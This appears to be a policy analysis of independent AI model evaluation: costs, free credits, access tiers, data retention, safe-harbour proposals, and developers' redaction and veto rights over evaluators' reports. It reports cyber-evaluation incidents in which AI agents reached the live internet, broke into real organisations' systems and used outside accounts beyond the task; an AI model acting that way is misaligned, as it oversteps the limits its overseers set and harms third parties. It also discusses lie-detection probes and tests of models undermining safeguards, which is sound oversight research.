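Lowering a model's reasoning effort also saves money, but its effect on scores is hard to predict. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But they mostly ran each setting once, and on a 50-task test, chance could easily hide a gain of ten points. Their "high" setting for Claude models also allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result is weak evidence about a model at full effort. METR, by contrast, keeps running a model until performance stops improving, whatever the cost, according to the philosopher Toby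 Ord. It does this for its best-known measure, the length of task a model can complete. That suits a test of what a model can do, but few other testers could afford it.

Testers can reduce costs by running fewer, carefully chosen tasks instead of testing fewer models. On older question-and-answer tests, researchers kept nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. On agent tests, keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of past attempts solved gives a smaller saving, a factor of 2 to 3.5. This method works for ranking models of similar ability, but it discards tasks that earlier models almost never solved, which are the most informative ones for a tester looking for a new dangerous capability.

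### Free credits and independence

Developers cover some of the cost of testing by giving testers free use of their models. Princeton University thanks OpenAI and Google for credits to test their models, without giving an amount. In *Financial Transparency*, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, values its access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at $120,000 in March 2026. That is three times the cost of the 21,730 runs, but these subscriptions are for OpenAI's own products and wouldn't necessarily let a researcher run a benchmark through the public API.

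METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove in its reports on companies. METR also now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, posting earlier as elizabethbarnes, was open to such donations within limits. In the same post, the founder acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the example of free model access, which several companies had provided even when METR wasn't evaluating a particular model.

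The case against free credits is that a tester who depends on them has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, which can stop providing them. A tester who refuses the developer's cash still has that reason, because the credits replace money the tester would otherwise have to raise, up to $10,000 a run.

However, outsiders who can't afford to test a model provide no check on its developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* warns that without subsidies, reliable testing will become concentrated in the companies that build the models. Credits don't give a developer direct control over the results. Testers of a pre-release checkpoint depend on the developer's goodwill even without credits, because nobody can buy access to it.

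Free credits can distort a comparison even if the tester is honest. Suppose one developer's credits pay for 1,570 attempts on its model, and the tester can afford only 200 on a rival's. The chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points is then about 26%, compared with 80% if both models got 1,570 attempts. Testers should therefore publish the value of each developer's credits and the number of attempts they ran on each model.

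Funding from other sources avoids the problem. In July 2026, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave $600,000 for computing to Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks. The grant was 15 times the cost of the study by Kapoor and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists paid work for developers, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch AI says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting such work, and it commits to disclosing industry sponsorship.

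### Can more queries make up for less access?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how far one resource can replace another by varying three at once: how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing it had. The "auditor" was a probe, a small neural network trained for each task, and the probe's size was the measure of computing. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

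In one task, the probe estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this, and the probe used 4 to 100 queries to each. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04–0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02–0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01–0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is calculated by subtracting one average of the model's outputs from another, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

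Access mattered more for detecting manipulation, where a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the chance that the probe rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

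The lie detection experiments used four downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Without access to any hidden layers, the probe reached 0.90 on the same scale from 3,000 transcripts. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing on average, although Mistral's model was an exception. For that model, extra transcripts could also make up for missing access.

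The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie. An auditor of a frontier model wouldn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so the lower figure is more relevant.

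These results only partly apply to tests of dangerous capabilities. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input, had fewer than 900 parameters, and answered every query, with no refusals or filters. The language models were much more realistic, but the probe detected lies in existing transcripts, so nobody had to elicit the models' best performance. Goyal and colleagues also didn't vary the kinds of access that capability testers most often ask for, such as a helpful-only version or the ability to turn filters on and off.

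A benchmark score, like the gap between groups, is calculated by averaging outputs, so extra queries probably help measure it more than access to hidden layers does once the filters are off. With the filters on, some answers are missing, and extra queries can't narrow the range of possible scores that this leaves. For Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, that range was at least 37 points wide.

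## Who may test, and on what terms?

Anyone who pays for a public endpoint can test the model behind it, under the same terms as every other customer. These terms usually ban uses such as weapons work and cyberattacks, and let the developer suspend accounts for violations. They often also forbid using the model's outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbids bypassing the model's guardrails to get harmful output without the company's permission, so anyone who wants to test the safeguards this way needs that permission first.

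A test for dangerous abilities can look just like misuse. A researcher who repeated SecureBio's refusal study without an agreement would send each model 3,980 high-risk biology requests, the kind that developers' monitoring is meant to catch. If the developer suspended the account halfway through, the researcher would lose the rest of the results. Researchers who fear this may choose milder prompts for the developers that enforce their rules most strictly, which makes the comparison between developers unfair.

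### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers' terms of service deter honest researchers, who fear lawsuits and the loss of their accounts. It asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for such work (a technical safe harbour). Developers can't easily tell researchers from attackers by their prompts, so the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that developers could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

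One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. This is a weak argument against the legal promise, which depends on what someone did, and that can be judged afterwards. It is a stronger argument against the technical promise, because an attacker whose account stays open during an investigation can keep getting answers from the model.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, extended the idea by calling for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. Sharing matters because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's.

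After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. But much of what developers have offered since is special access for people they approve in advance. The 2024 paper argues that such programmes are a poor substitute because the developer chooses who gets in. Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour clauses among the terms that developers and evaluators could write into their contracts, but the 2024 proposal was mainly for testers without contracts.

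A safe harbour also protects only the tester. It leaves any filters on, so a protected researcher gets the same refusals as any other customer.

### Private questions and 30 days of retention

Some testers can accept a developer's usage policy but not its keeping their prompts. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies this rule on every platform that offers such models. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode customers' earlier zero-retention agreements.

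Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

The rule conflicted with the testing policy of ARC Prize, whose abstract puzzles are supposed to be new to the model. To test a closed model, ARC Prize must send its unpublished questions to the developer's servers, so it requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider. Even then, it calls these questions "semi-private" because some may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and watches for signs that models are overfitting to the hidden questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to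 run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June, but offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

Anthropic's assurance about training addresses the largest danger, but ARC Prize can't verify it, and a copy kept for 30 days can also leak by accident or theft. ARC Prize uses the same questions for every developer, so a company that obtained them could get higher scores with all its later models, and nobody outside the company could measure the advantage. The refusal was therefore reasonable, although it left the public without a verified score for Anthropic's best available model.

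The retention rule covers only models that Anthropic designates as especially capable. Claude Opus 5, released in July, isn't one of them, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives semi-private scores for it from launch day.

In September, Anthropic announced a different system for business customers. The monitoring data will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and automated systems will search it for signs of misuse and alert the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that a month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts.

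The policy was narrower than that headline suggests. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default. The temporary exception applied to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and only for eligible customers' "own internal business applications". It didn't mention the Mythos models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE's repost of Amazon's announcement, says the exception lasts until 31 December 2026 on Amazon's platforms. A public benchmark may not count as an internal business application, so an evaluator would have to ask whether the exception applies.

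ARC Prize has evidently been able to test both models. By late November, its *Results* listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on the first version of its test and 89.2% on the second. Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and 93.8% on those versions, and 97.72% on the third, in which the model plays unfamiliar games. The table doesn't give the retention terms. Given ARC Prize's policy, Anthropic most likely granted it zero retention, perhaps through the temporary exception. A less prominent tester with private questions still faces the 30-day default.

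### Early access for safety researchers

Researchers who want access to a model before its release have to accept further conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* asked them to build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause serious harm unless further safeguards were added. Applications closed three weeks later. OpenAI said the programme didn't replace its formal testing by outside organisations.

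OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed only safety research. A study of whether a model could help with a cyberattack would qualify, but a general comparison of coding ability probably wouldn't. Researchers couldn't share their access, so colleagues who wanted to check a result needed their own. OpenAI could read prompts and answers to enforce the terms, which would be a problem for anyone with private test questions. It could also end access without notice, which could leave a test unfinished.

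The terms also banned distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one, and any use of outputs "to train a model". The ban on distillation protects OpenAI from competitors, but the second ban, read literally, also rules out some ordinary research methods. A tester couldn't train a small classifier to recognise refusals, or a lie detector like the one Goyal and colleagues trained on transcripts. An exception for models used only to analyse the test would solve this at little risk to OpenAI.

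### Programmes for vetted users

Developers also offer less restricted versions of released models to people they have vetted. OpenAI launched one such program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a system that checks users' identities and gives cybersecurity researchers more permissive models for legitimate defensive work. They point out that it doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. Even a well-qualified biosecurity group can't use it to measure what a model knows about pathogens.

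Anthropic's equivalent is the Mythos line. According to Forrester, Mythos 5 was open in June 2026 to the US government, approved biology researchers and the partners in Project Glasswing. FIS, a financial technology company and Glasswing partner, uses the models to test its own systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the users of Mythos 5.1 as vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Covered Models* calls them "approved partners" and tells interested customers to contact their Anthropic account team.

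| Route | Who can use it | Is evaluation a permitted purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Any customer | Yes, within the usage policy |
| OpenAI's early access, 2024–25 | Safety researchers whose applications OpenAI accepted | Yes, for safety research only |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted cybersecurity researchers | For defensive cybersecurity work; not for other fields |
| Claude Mythos models | Approved partners, mainly in cybersecurity and the life sciences | No general rule published; outside evaluators use private agreements |

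These programmes select people by what they want to do with the model. A company that wants to find vulnerabilities in its own software fits well, but an evaluator who wants to publish how good the model is at finding them needs the same version and may not fit at all. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5 as invited evaluators, although *Claude's Benchmark Problems* states that it couldn't be independently evaluated because it wasn't publicly released.

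Anthropic's list doesn't name eligible countries either. Nationality can still decide who gets access, as the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 showed.

Comparisons are harder when companies set their own admission rules. If a team gets an OpenAI model with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and an Anthropic model with fewer safeguards for biology, it can't compare the two on equal terms in either subject.

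### What developers stand to lose

Developers have reasons to be selective. Hurel and colleagues, with input from 39 experts, identified seven security risks in giving outsiders access. An adversary could steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Someone could steal login details or accidentally expose sensitive information, and an evaluator's access could stay open after the work has ended.

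For testers who can only send requests, the experts rated bypassing safeguards a high risk. They rated theft a medium risk, because a customer can train an imitation on a model's answers. The risk of theft rises to high when testers can read the weights. Letting testers change the weights is the riskiest kind of access overall. These ratings are expert judgements, and few of the examples behind them involve evaluators. In the closest example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

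The ratings have no separate row for querying a model without its safeguards, although stolen login details are worth much more in that case.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

Hurel and colleagues limited their analysis to risks caused by people, but models under test can also create risks. Two months after they published their analysis, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The environment should have been offline, but someone had misconfigured it.

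OpenAI (2026) described a similar failure at Irregular, one of its outside testers. Irregular had told the models, and believed, that they had no internet access. In one exercise, the target's invented name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. It had also found related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

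In the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, the internet access was deliberate. The institute wanted its agents to work under conditions close to a real attacker's, and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. According to its technical report, which Willison quotes, it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. It knew of no real-world harm. Two cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's model, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies as Claude Mythos 5. Without the number of attempts by each model, these counts can't show which was more prone to such behaviour.

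The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack but not what they could do on the open internet. The agents used real outside accounts and services in ways the task didn't require, although no model escaped its test environment. The institute stressed the latter point, the news site CyberScoop reports. It stopped the tests, and later the same day it disabled access to the models for all its users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It told OpenAI about the activity six days after detecting it.

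OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how the company identifies risky evaluations and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, login details, monitoring, when to stop a test, and incident reporting. About a month after the incidents, Anthropic announced its rule that outside evaluations must run with the blocking classifiers on.

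Anthropic's rule may prevent some accidents, but it also prevents outsiders from getting results without the classifiers. Better isolation would deal with the cause of Irregular's accident without losing those results. A tester can try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run, and use target names that can't exist as real addresses. These precautions also make the score more trustworthy, because a model with accidental internet access has a resource the testers assumed it lacked.

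The institute's case involves a trade-off, because an agent that can't download tools may score lower than an attacker's agent would. Testers could supply local copies of the usual tools or allow connections only to approved sites, and tell the agent exactly what is off limits. These restrictions would make the test less realistic, but testers could report them along with the score.

### Protecting the model without spoiling the test

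Many of the security measures that Hurel and colleagues propose would hardly affect a test. Evaluators could log in with hardware keys, and their access could expire automatically when the work ends. Developers could vet evaluators' staff and security before granting access. Contracts could require evaluators to report a breach and to tell the developer within a set number of hours if they discover a dangerous capability.

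To protect the weights, both this study and Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer's hardware that keep data hidden from the rest of the machine. Tlaie and Farrell also describe an arrangement that lets evaluators run any analysis they like on a model but not copy its parameters. In principle, this gives testers most of the scientific benefit of holding the weights with much less risk of theft. The paper regarded testing on the developer's premises as preferable but not yet feasible. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 and OpenAI's autumn pilots suggest it has since become feasible, at least for a few organisations.

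Other measures would make results less informative or harder to check. Hurel and colleagues suggest endpoints limited to the agreed task, which would stop an evaluator from following up a surprising result. They also suggest that developers review evaluators' query patterns, but a developer that reads the queries sees the private questions that ARC Prize tries to protect. Tlaie and Farrell list differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out individual records. If a developer applied it to measurements of a model's internals, testers would need more data to find the same effect.

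Contracts that require evaluators to destroy their data could do the most lasting damage, because later testers may need the saved answers. Developers have fair reasons to require this, since transcripts from a model without safeguards may contain dangerous instructions, and a large collection could help someone train another model to imitate it. A contract could instead let a trusted third party keep an encrypted copy, which another evaluator could open to check a disputed result.

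## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

A customer who tests a model through its public endpoint doesn't need the developer's approval to publish the results. Weidener and colleagues, for example, could publish Claude's high refusal rates without showing Anthropic a draft. An evaluator with privileged access usually signs a contract first, because the developer is sharing information that it keeps from customers and competitors. The contract determines how much control the developer has over the evaluator's report.

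The weakest form of control is an accuracy review, in which the developer points out mistakes in a draft and the evaluator decides whether to correct them. In a confidentiality review, the developer asks the evaluator to remove confidential information, but the evaluator can refuse. A redaction right lets the developer remove information even if the evaluator objects. A veto lets the developer block a finding or an entire report.

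Contracts don't always use these names, and who makes the final decision about publication matters more than the wording. A clause that requires a developer's "review and approval" gives the developer a veto if it can withhold approval, though the phrase may sound like an accuracy review.

### One edit to the gpt-oss review

When METR reviewed OpenAI's adversarial training of gpt-oss in 2025, its nondisclosure agreement required it to share its account with OpenAI for review and approval. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request but didn't change its conclusions. Its earlier report on GPT-5 went through a similar process, and those conclusions didn't change either.

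The edit removed a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers unpublished drafts confidential. The change was small, but it concerned the main disagreement between METR and OpenAI, over whether OpenAI had given clear criteria for its "High" risk rating. Readers can see that OpenAI's answer didn't satisfy METR, but not whether OpenAI had changed what it wrote about the criteria before publication.

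OpenAI let METR publish the criticism itself, so in this case the veto worked much like a confidentiality review. But an evaluator who needs approval may tone down a draft before the developer sees it, and a list of the developer's edits wouldn't show that.

METR was able to be more open about drafts when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one that allowed for Anthropic's planned changes, and a description of the differences, so readers can see how those changes affected METR's judgement. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

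An evaluator can also check what a developer removes from its own reports. When Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and addressed the redactions in its review. METR later reported that five passages had been redacted.

Anthropic had more influence over METR's summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1, which appeared in Anthropic's own system card in September 2026. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR signed off on the final version (METR, 2026). Readers don't know what the draft contained. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days.

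### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Redactions had a much larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

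Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one wouldn't have surprised them. METR also thought AI accounted for most of the increase, roughly 80% by its subjective estimate.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

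Redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can partly check how fast Anthropic is improving, because METR published an analysis of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, although the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about task difficulty. Readers will find it harder to check whether AI caused the acceleration, because METR relied partly on redacted evidence to weigh the competing explanations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have little basis for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

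METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR thinks they have to do so "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

The public evidence may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Details of what worked best would help competitors most and may also be the strongest evidence of acceleration, so the public version could make that evidence look weaker than it is. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying this. But the redacted material could include reasons for doubt, and outsiders can't tell whether it does.

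METR published a disagreement with Anthropic even though Anthropic had the right to redact the review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could also describe a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public August version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly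 two" would have told readers more. Only someone who had read both versions and was free to describe the difference could tell the public about the private wording.

### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-related information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public.

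In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides what falls within those categories. This redaction right sounds narrower than the one that applied to the November assessment, which covered any non-public information. METR started that assessment in August, so an older agreement may have applied. The new categories may also be so broad that the difference hardly matters.

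Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison fits METR's access better than the terms on which it can publish. Bank examiners report to a regulator that can act on confidential findings, while METR has no such powers and must rely mainly on informing the public.

On 27 November, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic asking about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White repeated the earlier reason, that the information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

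Anthropic's argument is strongest for details of how it speeds up research. Rivals could copy them, which would harm Anthropic's business and, if rapid AI progress is dangerous, the public too. The argument is weaker against letting a parliamentary committee read the report in confidence, an option that White's letter doesn't discuss. Outsiders also can't tell whether a redaction mainly protects the public or Anthropic's commercial lead, because the same information may affect both. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all, and he wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

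### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

METR and Redwood Research had much less time to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to work on seven agreed questions. Even without redactions, a fixed list of questions can limit what evaluators publish, because they may have no chance to investigate anything else.

However, the public could examine more of the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, notes that the report has a methods appendix, though it leaves out the prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as METR's staff. The two cases suggest that giving evaluators wider access may not give the public more evidence, because developers will want to redact more when evaluators see more of their secrets.

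Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and the public could tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Developers could also learn from one another's safety work, which is hard to share privately because of social and legal barriers between competitors.

The last of these benefits seems to conflict with Anthropic's wish to keep information from competitors. The conflict is smaller than it looks for Cotra's examples, which include monitoring and training models to behave well, because a developer could publish much about these without revealing how to build a more capable model. The conflict is harder to avoid for METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was about the speed of research, because much of the evidence about risk was also valuable to competitors.

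### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI's published protocols for its November 2026 pilots cover disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. Some of the evaluators have described their own terms in more detail.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

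The word "request" leaves it unclear whether Transluce could refuse a redaction. Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's management but is part of OpenAI's governance. So in a serious dispute, the request would probably work like a right to redact.

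Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing any results about such models. The board committee will receive the full findings. This gives people with authority over OpenAI a chance to act on a serious problem, but the public may never hear about it.

Apollo Research plans to publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to undermine their safeguards, and one on evaluations, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it considers this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot.

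The rule is stricter for information from conversations with staff. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if the logs show the gap. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

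The rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI veto any accurate account that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere, and OpenAI's limits on access make independent confirmation harder. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approach Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may deter employees from reporting something embarrassing.

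OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. It also pointed out that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers nevertheless find the conditions unacceptable.

Publication is less central to Goodfire's pilot. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR has more independence in its pilot because it can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

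The known publication terms give developers very different amounts of control.

| Work | What the developer can do before publication | Closest type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer's test at a public endpoint | Nothing | None |
| METR's gpt-oss review (OpenAI) | Withhold approval | Veto, which led to one edit |
| METR's Mythos 5.1 summary (Anthropic) | Edit the text, subject to METR's sign-off | Joint editing |
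| METR's November 2026 assessment (Anthropic) | Redact any non-public information | Redaction right |
| METR's embedded team (Anthropic) | Require redactions in set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Redaction right |
| Apollo's pilot (OpenAI) | Request redactions; decline to confirm staff accounts | Confidentiality review, plus a veto over staff accounts that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere |
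| Transluce's pilot (OpenAI) | Request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Probably a redaction right, plus a veto over results on internal-only models |

None of these agreements limits the developer to an accuracy review.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, had called for stronger terms. Under its proposal, evaluators would have full editorial control and would publish their findings and evidence. Developers could redact information only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

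Anthropic's redactions in November might have met part of this test, because details of how a company speeds up research could count as intellectual property. However, the letter would also require a time limit, and White's reply to the UK committee gives no date for releasing the information. A date would make sense for this kind of secret, because its commercial value falls as competitors catch up. Publishing the evidence a year later wouldn't help anyone respond to the risk in November 2026, but it would let outsiders check whether METR had judged that risk well.

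The OpenAI pilots meet some of the letter's other conditions. Transluce has editorial control, and the board committee will get its unredacted findings. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes well beyond the redactions the letter allows. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later Transluce announced an agreement with weaker terms than the letter's. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and hopes for a more complete assessment in early 2027.

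The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Without it, even an evaluator with full editorial control has a reason to be cautious, because a developer that dislikes a report may not invite the evaluator back. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that risk affected what the evaluator wrote.

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting company Accenture on the same day as the Forum's letter. The announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), noted that no standards existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The Forum's letter says evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, so readers of Accenture's reports will need to know about any such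 business.

### How one missing score changes a comparison

Withheld results can make a comparison between developers misleading even if every published number is correct. Suppose two developers each release four models, and an evaluator scores how much each model could help with a cyberattack, from 0 to 100. Both developers' models score 20, 30, 40 and 50. Developer A lets the evaluator publish all four scores, which average 35. Developer B withholds its 50, so its published scores average 30. B's models then appear safer by five points on average, and B's highest published score is ten points lower than A's.

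Readers can correct for this only if the evaluator can disclose something about the missing score. If they know that B had a fourth result, which could be anything from 0 to 100, they can calculate that B's true mean is between 22.5 and 47.5. This range includes A's mean of 35, so they know they can't rank the two developers. If the evaluator can add that the missing score was higher than all the published ones, the range narrows to 32.5–47.5. Disclosing a rough band for the score, such as 41 to 60, reveals little more about the model but narrows the range further, to 32.75–37.5.

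The evaluator should also say which release is missing. Readers could then leave out A's fourth model too and compare each developer's first three, which have a mean of 30 for both. That comparison would be fair for the older models, but readers would still learn nothing about B's newest model, which is probably the one they most want to know about.

The timing of the decision to withhold a result also matters. If B decided after seeing the score, it may have done so because the score looked bad. A rule set before testing, like OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models, prevents this kind of selection. But the published results can still be unrepresentative, because a company's unreleased models are often more capable than its released ones.

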